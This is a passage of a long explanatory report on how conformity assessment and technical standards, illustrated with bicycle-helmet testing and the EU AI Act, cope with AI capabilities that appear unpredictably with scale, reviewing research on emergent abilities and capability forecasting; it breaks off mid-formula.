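# Conformity assessment and technical standards for AI capabilities that emerge unpredictably with scale

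## How conformity assessment works, and what sudden capability gains do to it

Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process or organisation meets requirements written in advance. Testing a helmet by dropping it onto an anvil is conformity assessment, and so is auditing a factory's records. Governments rely on it where buyers cannot judge safety by looking. With the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, governments have begun to extend it to AI, including the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and software agents.

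The method can miss dangerous abilities in such models. Developers have made them more capable largely by training them with more computation, and sometimes a larger model has an ability that its smaller predecessors lacked and that nobody had forecast. If the ability is dangerous, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, the standard in force may contain no test for it. The later sections cover, in order, forecasting what a model will be able to do, choosing models, testing them, reporting the results, certification, and revising the standard.

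### From a standard to a certificate

A technical standard is a document that sets requirements and, usually, the methods for testing whether they are met. For example, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) publishes EN 1078, *Helmets for pedal cyclists and for users of skateboards and roller skates* (2012), which covers construction, field of vision, shock absorption, the chin strap and marking.

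"Protects the head" is too vague to test, so the committee set a measurable limit. A laboratory puts the helmet on a metal headform with an accelerometer inside and drops it onto a metal anvil at 5.42 metres per second, the speed of a fall from about one and a half metres. The peak acceleration must not exceed 250 g, or 250 times the acceleration of gravity, in any impact. The laboratory repeats the drop with helmets that it has heated, chilled or aged under ultraviolet light, according to *CE EN 1078 Bicycle Helmets*, a help page from the manufacturer Sweet Protection. The American rule allows 300 g but uses a faster drop, 6.2 metres per second onto the flat anvil. Experts set both limits by judging how much protection is enough.

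*Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard better known as ISO/IEC 17000, comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It defines conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", where a specified requirement is any stated need or expectation, whether detailed or general. The work begins with sampling. Under EN 1078, the laboratory takes four helmets of each size. Testing means determining a characteristic by a set procedure, here the drop test. Inspection allows more judgement, because an expert examines the object and may assess it against a general requirement, such as that no edge be likely to injure the wearer. Somebody then reviews whether the samples and tests were adequate, decides whether they demonstrate conformity and, if they do, issues a statement of conformity.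 ISO/IEC 17000 calls this last step attestation. Such checks are then repeated systematically to keep the statement valid, which is called surveillance. The issuing body can suspend or withdraw the statement if the product no longer conforms.

ISO/IEC also sort assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the maker checks its own helmet. In a second-party assessment, the checker has a user's interest in the product, like a bicycle-hire company testing helmets before it orders them. A third party is independent of the maker and has no such interest. ISO/IEC call first-party attestation a declaration and reserve "certification" for third-party attestation, though everyday usage ignores the difference. For example, American helmet makers and importers label each helmet with what the *Bicycle Helmets Business Guidance* from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC)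 calls a certification. They issue it themselves based on a testing programme, so in ISO/IEC's terms it is a declaration. In the EU, a helmet must undergo type-examination under *Regulation (EU) 2016/425 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), in which an outside body examines the technical design and attests that it meets the law's requirements.

Two of ISO/IEC's notes on these terms matter for AI because developers hire outside evaluators and governments test models themselves. Under one note, an outside firm that acts on the maker's behalf and under its control still performs a first-party activity. The other includes regulators who enforce consumer-protection law among its examples of bodies that represent a user interest. A government institute that tests a model would therefore arguably be a second party, though most people would call it a third party.

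Accreditation is third-party attestation that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of assessment. In the EU, a national accreditation body grants it, and CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024) describes it as the last level of public control in the system. Each level has its own standard. Accreditation bodies work to ISO/IEC 17011, testing laboratories to ISO/IEC 17025 and product certifiers to ISO/IEC 17065, while a product such as a bicycle helmet has to meet EN 1078. CEN-CENELEC prefers ISO/IEC 17065 for third-party assessment of the AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, meaning those in sensitive uses such as hiring or medical devices. Its report has less than a page on testing general-purpose models.

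### The organisations that write standards and tests for AI

ISO and IEC share a subcommittee on artificial intelligence, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Its best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. In Europe, CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021 to draft AI standards, including those for the AI Act. The European Commission prefers to build on international standards where it can, but it found the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 inconsistent with the Act and asked for a new standard on quality management. ETSI, the third European standards body that the EU recognises, began in telecommunications, and its AI work is mainly on security.

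The American counterpart is NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Department of Commerce agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary guidelines. It houses the government's centre for AI standards and testing, which began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, the Secretary of Commerce re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, the abbreviation used below). Its current name, taken from the title of its NIST web page, is the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The change probably follows from an executive order of 29 September 2026 that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The centre's staff make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities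 that may threaten national security, and help industry write voluntary standards. NIST does not list certification among the centre's tasks.

Government testers compare measurement methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which does not write formal standards. UK AISI (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until a meeting in San Diego, after which the UK became its coordinator, according to the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, does not write formal standards either, but many developers use its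 tests, including MLPerf for computing speed and AILuminate for harmful chatbot answers.

### Harmonised standards, the presumption of conformity and the Code of Practice

Following a standard is normally voluntary. In the EU it stays voluntary even when the standard supports a law, but the reward for following it changes. A harmonised standard is one that CEN, CENELEC or ETSI writes at the Commission's request, and *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) divides the process into six steps. The Commission issues a request, a technical committee drafts the text, national standards bodies comment on it in an enquiry and then vote on it formally, and the standards organisation publishes the result. Finally, the Commission checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The Commission cited the helmet standard under the current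 regulation on protective equipment in March 2018.

From that point, a manufacturer whose helmet meets the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities and courts take the helmet to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission, the burden of proof shifts to public authorities, who must disprove conformity. A manufacturer may work from the text of the law instead, but then it does not get the presumption.

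The AI Act also uses this presumption. Under Article 40, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models that conform to a cited standard are presumed to comply with the Act "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". That limit matters in practice because drafting committees work by consensus and, as Pouget and colleagues note, sometimes settle a dispute by leaving the contested material out.

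Suppose a model passes every test in a cited standard and later proves to have a dangerous ability that nobody foresaw and the standard did not test for. Because of the same limit, Article 40 does not settle whether the presumption still helps the developer. On a narrow reading, the standard never covered that ability, so the presumption does not help. On a broad reading, the standard covered the duty to evaluate the model and the developer fulfilled that duty as written, so an authority would have to prove the evaluation inadequate.

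So far nobody has had to choose, because the standards that the Commission has requested concern high-risk systems. They cover subjects such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and the work has run late. For general-purpose models, especially those with systemic risk (the Act's class for the most capable models), the document in use is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. The Commission has endorsed the Code, but it is voluntary and gives no presumption of conformity, which the Commission says only harmonised standards can give. Signatories therefore still have to show that they comply. Under Article 55 of the Act, a provider of a model with systemic risk may rely on an approved code to do this until a harmonised standard exists. A provider that stays outside the code must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

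### Four assumptions of product testing

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers can train a series of increasingly large models, plot each model's error against its size, data or training compute, and fit a curve through the points. The formula for that curve is a scaling law, which developers use to estimate how well a larger model will perform before they pay to train it. An emergent ability is one that larger models have, smaller models lack, and extrapolation from the smaller models did not predict. Researchers dispute how common such abilities are and how much they result from the scoring method, which the next section discusses. But a procedure designed for helmets makes four assumptions that a sudden gain in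 ability can violate.

**Conformity assessment assumes that the properties to test are known in advance.** ISO/IEC build this into their definition of an audit, noting that the requirements come before the audit so that the auditor knows what information to gather. Even bicycle helmet standards don't fully meet this assumption. A glancing blow twists the head, but the 2012 standard has no test for that. CEN's draft *Helmets for cyclists*, due to replace it in March 2027, adds an oblique impact test at 6.5 metres per second, with a limit of 35 radians per second on the rotation. The draft still sets no requirement for ventilation, because the committee knew of no standardised way to measure it. Even in 2012, though, any laboratory could buy a helmet and study how it twisted the head. A committee has much less evidence about an emergent ability, because it cannot examine the ability until somebody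 trains the larger model.

A committee can partly avoid this problem by specifying a procedure instead of a property. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, the object of an assessment may be a process or an organisation, and the requirements may be general. A standard can therefore require a developer to search for abilities that are not on any list, and an assessor can check that the search took place. Pouget and colleagues expect the standards for high-risk AI to rely on expert judgement in this way. Food-safety experts can set a limit for lead in parts per million after decades of experience with the same foods, but the field of AI is too new and too varied for that. The resulting certificate would be weaker, because it would attest only that the developer searched competently, and the system might still have an ability that the search missed.

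**Results from smaller versions carry over to larger ones.** Testing every helmet size on every possible head would cost too much, so the draft standard requires straight-impact tests on the smallest and largest headforms that fit, and rotation tests on the smallest alone. With measurements at both ends of a range, a tester can predict with some confidence what happens in the middle. AI developers would like to reason the same way, because small models are cheap to train and test, but the model that matters most is usually the next one, which is larger than any they have measured. Scaling laws support extrapolating to it for quantities that change smoothly, such as a model's average error in predicting text. An emergent ability is by definition one that this extrapolation failed to predict, so the developer has to test for it on the full-sized model, after having paid to train it.

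**A safety test has to find the extreme case.** For a helmet, that is the least protection it gives. CPSC instructs testers to adjust the headform so that the impact falls on the area most likely to produce the highest acceleration, and under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) it tests a "worst case" combination of conditions, which may differ from helmet to helmet. Engineers can find that case because they understand foam, shells and straps. For a dangerous AI ability, the extreme is the model's best performance, and finding it depends on elicitation: the prompts, tools, computing time and further training that testers use to draw the ability out. If they make only a half-hearted attempt, the score will be low and falsely reassuring.

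Passing also means something different for a model than for a product such as a helmet. A helmet passes if the measured acceleration stays under the limit, whereas a model passes a test for a dangerous ability by failing at the task. Failure with one set of prompts and tools is weak evidence that the model would fail with others. If abilities always grew gradually, a score near zero would at least suggest that the danger was some way off, but it doesn't when abilities can jump.

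**A result holds until someone changes the product.** A type-examination certificate lasts at most five years and covers a type of helmet rather than a single specimen. The draft standard defines a type as helmets that do not differ in essential respects such as materials, dimensions or construction. A maker may repaint a helmet but may not swap the foam, and the rule works because engineers know which changes matter. Nobody has an equally settled list of the changes that matter for AI models. If abilities can appear suddenly, a modest amount of extra training may matter a great deal, so a developer cannot judge a change by its size alone.

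A model can also gain abilities without any change to its file, because users find better prompts, connect it to new tools or let it compute for longer on each problem. Helmets change in use too, and CPSC requires a label warning that a helmet may no longer protect its owner after a blow, even if the damage is invisible. That damage reduces protection the laboratory has already measured, but a model with better tools may gain abilities that nobody has tested. Certifiers normally deal with changes after certification through surveillance, and how often they need to do it depends on how fast the product can change. An interval of five years may suit helmets. The right interval for an AI model depends on how suddenly abilities arrive and how much warning there is, both of which need to be determined by experiment.

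## What experiments show about sudden and unpredictable capabilities

A model's test score can rise unexpectedly because the scoring rule turns steady improvement into a jump, because the ability itself appears abruptly, or because the ability improves steadily but nobody forecast it. Researchers have debated since 2022 how much each of these contributes, and a standard needs a different remedy for each. A finer test of smaller models would give warning of a jump caused by the scoring rule, but if the ability really does appear abruptly, smaller models may show no sign of it on any test.

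### The first reports of emergent abilities

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Its average error, called the loss, falls smoothly as developers add data, compute and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model).

Scores on particular tasks do not always rise smoothly with scale. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which scores stayed at random guessing across several model sizes and then rose sharply. They called these abilities emergent. Some of their examples are listed below, with the scale at which each ability first appeared in the named model family.

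| Task | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| Maths word problems, worked step by step | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ | 68 billion |
| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 280 billion |
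| Recognising which sense of a word a sentence uses (Word in Context) | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

OpenAI built GPT-3, and Google and DeepMind built the others. These models are long out of date, and current ones do such tasks easily. The results are still a useful record of how experts can misread a low score.

The Word in Context benchmark is the clearest case. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on it, even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size with a different architecture. Google later scaled PaLM, which had the same general architecture as GPT-3, from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, and the score rose well above chance. GPT-3's developers had treated a result from one size of model as possible evidence about the whole type. A safety assessor who sees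 a model fail at a dangerous task could likewise wrongly conclude that larger models of the same type would fail too.

The scale at which an ability appears is also not fixed. On 14 tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while two models more than twice its size did not, possibly because its training data was better. One team found that training models to follow instructions helped only at about 68 billion parameters or more, but another soon achieved similar behaviour with 11 billion. A compute threshold meant to identify models with a particular ability may therefore be too high a year later.

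### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Wei and colleagues pointed out a possible flaw in their own evidence. Many of the tasks gave no credit for partly correct answers, which can hide gradual progress. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) developed this point into a general explanation and tested it.

Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, and each step succeeds independently with probability *p*. The model then completes the task with probability *p*²⁰.

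| Chance of success at each step | Average number of failed steps | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.98 | 0.4 | 67% |

The same answers can give different pictures of a model's progress, depending on what is counted. The number of failed steps falls by about half each time, while the model goes from hardly ever completing the task to usually completing it.

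Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to scaling laws. They assume that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters *N*, so that loss = (*N*/*c*)^α, where *c* is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability of producing the right token is then *e*^(−loss), and the probability of getting all *n* tokens of an answer right is roughly that probability raised to the power *n*. This estimate treats successive tokens as independent, which they acknowledge is not true, but the resulting curves look much like the published jumps.

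Small tests make the problem worse because a model that gets most steps right can still score zero. With a 0.80 chance of getting each step right, a model completes slightly more than one task in a hundred, so it would fail every task in a 100-task test about one time in three. At 0.70 per step, it would fail every task more than nine times in ten.

In the first of three checks of the explanation, the team had four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the team scored the answers by exact match, performance jumped as the models got larger. When they rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, remove or change to reach the correct answer, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models beat chance under exact match.

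"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Models showed signs of emergence under at most five of its 39 preferred scoring rules. Over 92% of the emergent abilities in a list that a researcher had compiled by hand appeared under two rules: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that is 1 if the model's most probable option is correct and 0 otherwise. For LaMDA, whose outputs were public, jumps under the multiple-choice grade disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

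Finally, the researchers deliberately produced jumps by changing how they scored a family of small networks that classified handwritten characters. Accuracy rose steadily as the networks grew, but when the researchers gave credit only for classifying every image in a sequence correctly, a seemingly emergent ability appeared.

This is strong evidence about arithmetic and about how easily a scoring rule can mislead, but it does not explain every reported case. The 92% figure describes where jumps appeared, and the team could test only a few models to see whether each jump would vanish under another rule. They acknowledge that language models may still have emergent abilities. A finer score also does not always make a jump predictable. On six BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on the correct answers improved while the ordinary score was still near chance, but they could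 not tell from this when the ordinary score would rise.

A sudden jump in a model's score may also be a jump in danger, even if it comes from an all-or-nothing scoring rule. If an attack on a computer network has 20 necessary steps, an attacker who completes 19 may gain nothing. The all-or-nothing score then measures the harm, and the number of completed steps gives early warning of it. A standard could use both.

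### Abilities that still appear abruptly

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that some jumps remain under a continuous measure, so scoring rules do not cause every jump. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. Scores on eight of these improved from the start. On the other four, two collections of exam questions and two sets of school maths problems in different languages, scores stayed at chance until the pre-training loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then began to climb. Models with the same loss had about the same score, whatever their size.

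The team then rescored the exam questions using the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and the threshold remained. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, as the sceptics would expect, but Du and colleagues explain why this was not progress on the task. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% has a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, where lower is better. A model that often gives a high probability to a wrong answer scores worse than that. It can therefore improve its score just by spreading its probabilities more evenly, without learning any answers, and no model did better than 0.75 until its loss passed the threshold. A continuous measure can thus improve when performance on the task does not.

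When the amount of training data is fixed, an ability that requires a loss below some threshold also requires a minimum model size. Suppose a model with *N* parameters has a loss of *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^α, where *L*∞ is the loss that remains however large the model becomes, and *N*₀ and α are positive constants. An ability that requires a loss below η then requires at least *N*₀ × (η − *L*∞)^(−1/α) parameters. Every smaller model scores at chance, so extrapolating from their scores gives a chance score for the next model, even if it is large enough to have the ability.

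Scores began to improve at this threshold and then rose gradually, so frequent testing could catch the rise early. But a standard could not adopt a loss of 2.2 as a general limit, because loss depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), later work confirmed that models with equal loss have similar abilities even if their architectures differ, as long as they are trained on the same data.

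It is also unclear which ability appeared at the threshold. To do well on a multiple-choice exam benchmark, a model has to know the answers and give them in the required format. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that learning the format causes the jump on MMLU. If so, the model may have had some of the knowledge before the jump. This explanation fits the maths problems less well, because they have no answer options.

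Zhao and colleagues studied how chance affects whether a capability seems to appear suddenly. In each training run, a number called the seed determines the random starting parameters and the random order of the data. Developers usually train one model of each size, so they see the result of only one seed. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that mostly failed and a group that mostly succeeded. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size. A researcher with one run per size would see a jump where the results happened to switch from the failing group to the successful one, but a different seed could produce a smooth line.

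One change in these experiments was abrupt even across all the seeds. In a series of progressively deeper models, highly successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, well before most runs succeeded. The split between these runs and the rest was also visible in a continuous, loss-based measure, so the scoring rule did not create it.

Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so researchers imitated the process with Qwen2.5, an open language model. They reset its last parts to random values 80 times and trained each copy on a mixture of news text and exam questions. With 10% exam questions, copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter version fell into two groups, those that could answer in the right format and those that could not. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter version performed at chance or better. The overall training loss showed no such split, so a developer watching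 only the loss would not have known which kind of model it had.

This weakens the case for certifying AI models by type, as helmets are. Type certification works for helmets because those from the same mould protect about equally well. Models trained by the same recipe may differ in their abilities, so a developer that retrains a model would have to test it again. If one small model fails a test, another of the same size may still pass. In the experiments, this variation was greatest near the size at which an ability first became possible, and it mostly disappeared in larger models. It is unknown how much the most capable models vary in this way.

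Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when abilities appear during a single training run. They used five sizes of Pythia, a family of small models with copies, or checkpoints, saved throughout training. The models ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The researchers measured the probability of a single correct token, so errors could not multiply over several steps. The probability stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The timing of the jump varied by seed. Larger models got there earlier on average, and some small ones never did.

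The researchers also traced the jump to a change in attention, the mechanism by which a model selects which earlier tokens to use in predicting the next one. Just before the ability appeared, several attention heads, the units that make up this mechanism, changed from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating on the relevant tokens. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns of 16 heads into the checkpoint from before the jump, most of the ability appeared there too. In an artificial task where they knew the correct pattern, supplying it from the beginning made learning smooth and almost immediate.

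Baherwani and colleagues' experiment is the best of these for showing that some jumps are real, because it intervenes on the cause. However, the models and tasks were very simple, and the later checkpoints were 1,000 training steps apart, so "abruptly" means within that interval. It is uncertain whether looking inside a model would give earlier warning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, says that an ability may appear suddenly even though its mechanism developed gradually, but in Baherwani and colleagues' tasks the mechanism also arrived abruptly. The review also concludes that tests on intermediate checkpoints give only limited assurance about the finished model.

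### Jumps from reinforcement learning and run-time computing

The studies above mainly concern pre-training, but developers now put much of their effort into later stages. In reinforcement learning, one of these stages, a model attempts tasks, receives a reward when it succeeds, and is adjusted to earn more reward. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used this method to train two models, with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, on programming problems. Performance stayed low for a long time and then rose quickly. The same pattern appeared on artificial puzzles and on programs that simulate bouncing balls. In one run, performance later collapsed, so testing only the final model would have missed an ability that an earlier checkpoint had.

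These scores were all-or-nothing, since a program counted only if it passed every test. In reinforcement learning, such a score can also be the reward, and then it affects what the model learns, so the jump may not be only a product of the scoring rule. In the 20-step example, a model that succeeds at 80% of steps earns a reward about once in 87 attempts. At 60%, it earns one about once in 27,000 attempts and has almost nothing to learn from.

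*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyzes this process mathematically for mixtures of short and long tasks. The model masters the short tasks first. If the next tasks are much harder, nearly all its early rewards come from lucky guesses, which teach it little, so its performance plateaus for a long time. Once it begins to find correct solutions reliably, its success rate climbs to nearly 100%. In that case, the jump would be real, and partial credit might not reveal much progress during the plateau.

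A model's readiness to benefit from reinforcement learning can also develop abruptly. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment on checkpoints from different points in the training of OLMo-2, an open language model. Each checkpoint received 500 steps of reinforcement learning on school maths problems, with either correct or random rewards. The earliest checkpoints hardly improved with either. Later ones improved with correct rewards, and during mid-training, a separate stage that follows pre-training, random rewards suddenly began to produce large gains. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the model probably already had most of the ability and needed little further training to use it. Testing a model before reinforcement learning may therefore reveal little about how close it is to gaining an ability.

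A score can jump even when the model does not change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of models that suddenly became much better at adding large numbers when users prompted them to work step by step. More computing at run time can have a similar effect. If a user can recognise a successful attempt, as is often possible when breaking into a computer, the model can try again. A model with an 80% success rate per step completes the 20-step task about 1% of the time, but 100 independent attempts give it a 69% chance of at least one success. At 70% per step, the same number of attempts gives only an 8% chance. Extra computing lets a weaker model cross the threshold only if it was already fairly close.

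A finding that a model cannot do a task is incomplete unless it includes how much run-time computing the testers allowed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting capability as a function of run-time computing instead of as one score. How testers use the computing also matters, because if extra computing barely improves the results, the model may lack the ability or the testers may have used the computing badly.

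### Steady progress that nobody forecast

Many surprises may involve no sudden jump in ability. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, which the mathematician Terence Tao expected to "resist AIs for several years at least". OpenAI's o3 model then solved over 25% of them, compared with 2% for previous models, and later models have done far better. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, treat this as an example of the unpredictable emergence of abilities. The result shows that the forecast was wrong, but two scores are not enough to tell whether the ability appeared suddenly or grew steadily through versions that OpenAI did not release. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), models came close to the maximum score within months on many benchmarks that were meant to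 challenge them for years. Those results also don't show whether the abilities appeared suddenly.

Studies that measure the probabilities models assign to possible answers, as well as their final scores, give better evidence about why forecasts fail. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the result tracked training compute. On one set of science questions, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when they used the probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written. The share fell to 40% when they compared that probability only with those of the other listed options, and it was lower still when they used ordinary accuracy.

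Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the other three have 0.2 each, but wrongly if one of them has 0.6. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how probability shifts among the wrong options. Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem, and neither does using the Brier score, even though it is continuous. This newer result narrows the suggestion in the 2023 paper, which has the same lead author, that continuous scores are probably better for forecasting.

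*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had tried to predict scores from pre-training loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28 (61%), some scores got worse as models grew, some got better and then worse or the reverse, and some were noisy or had no trend. Only one group of these tasks showed the sudden gains usually called emergence, so 61% is not the frequency of emergent abilities.

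Results on the same task could also differ between studies. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one study found a clean trend and another found scores that rose and fell. The studies used different model architectures, prompts and numbers of answer options. Measuring the loss on a different text could even reverse which training data seemed better. Lourie and colleagues drew on only two projects, and they caution that better techniques may make such predictions more reliable. Until then, a trend found by one laboratory may not hold in another.

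Forecasters also lack data. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast milestones and became a study of the available records. Few records gave both a model's compute and its capabilities. Benchmarks and testing procedures had changed, and many of the results came from a few sources. With such records, even steady progress could surprise people.

### Finding the cause of a surprise

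A single unexpected score does not show what caused it, so an assessor can start by rescoring the saved answers with partial credit, which needs no new training. If the jump disappears, as it did for GPT-3's arithmetic, the scoring rule produced it. The assessor should also check that the finer score measures the ability. The Brier score on exam questions, for example, measured a change in the model's confidence instead.

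If the jump remains, the next step is to test models or checkpoints between the low score and the high one. A gradual rise would mean that progress was steady and the forecast was wrong or missing. If the rise stays sharp however closely the checkpoints are spaced, the ability probably appeared abruptly. Usually only the developer has the checkpoints, so only it can run this test or allow someone else to. The test would also have to use the same prompts, tools and run-time computing throughout, since changing any of them can itself produce a jump.

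The causes can occur together. A model may abruptly gain one missing skill, and an all-or-nothing score may exaggerate the effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, argues that the choice of scoring rule or the mix of tasks partly explains many reported jumps, and that others are real. The International AI Safety Report says researchers still disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are.

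A standard therefore cannot rely on one remedy. Finer scoring gives earlier warning of abilities that build up gradually, and frequent testing helps when progress is steady but forecasts are poor. Both may fail to give warning of an ability that appears abruptly.

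## Forecasting capabilities, and forecasts as a requirement

Finer scores and frequent tests measure existing models. Developers also need to estimate what their next model will be able to do, because some safeguards, such as protecting the model file from theft, must be in place before training produces a dangerous model. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for such estimates from its signatories.

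The usual forecasting method is to fit a curve to the scores of small models and extend it to a larger one. This fails when the small models all score near zero, because very different curves fit those scores equally well. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which a standard curve was fitted to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics contest for school pupils. The curve predicted a score close to 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which actually scored 12%. Since 2023, researchers have developed several ways around this problem.

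### Predicting one score from many others

A standard scaling law needs several models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes, and most open families have only three to five. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, pooled nearly 100 public models instead. Because some families get much more ability than others from the same compute, the team replaced compute with a measure of ability taken from ordinary benchmarks. Their method has four steps:

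1. Collect each model's scores on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming.
2. Reduce the scores to three numbers per model with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Among 77 models from 21 families, three numbers accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first, roughly a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%.
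3. Using only the weaker models, fit an S-shaped curve that relates the three numbers to the score on the task of interest.
4. Put a stronger model's three numbers into the curve and read off its predicted score.

The predicted error rate is *h* × σ(β·*S* + α), where *S* stands for the three ability numbers, σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and the fit determines *h*, β and α. Within one model family, the ability numbers rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so a developer can estimate them for a model it has not yet trained.

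The team fitted most of its curves to 47 models that had used no more compute than Llama-2-7B, and tested them on 30 stronger models. The tasks included four that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, such as unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers. With this many models, the apparent jumps became smooth curves, and the team predicted the rise much better than it could from compute alone. It published its formulas in May 2024, and the forecasts remained accurate when it checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

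Ruan and colleagues' method needs some models that already score slightly above chance and many models with scores on the same tests. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) addresses the second requirement by comparing the method with BenchPress, a technique for filling in missing scores, on a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. More than three quarters of the table was empty, and some benchmarks had scores for only two models. BenchPress did better on this table, but the paper concludes that Ruan and colleagues' method is better suited to predicting a model stronger than any in the table, which is the case that matters most for safety.

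Tests for dangerous abilities are likely to have the same shortage of data, since each developer runs many of them privately and in its own way. The method would also miss an ability unrelated to anything in the existing benchmarks, because the three numbers can only reflect what those benchmarks measure.

### Getting a signal from models that score zero

A model that fails a task may still be close to learning it. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) measured how close models were by fine-tuning them, or training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models began to succeed at a higher pre-training loss than models given only a few examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning therefore revealed the ability in weaker models, and more fine-tuning data revealed it in weaker models still.

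The researchers took checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on different amounts of data. They described each set of results with a line that stays flat and then bends upwards:

score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

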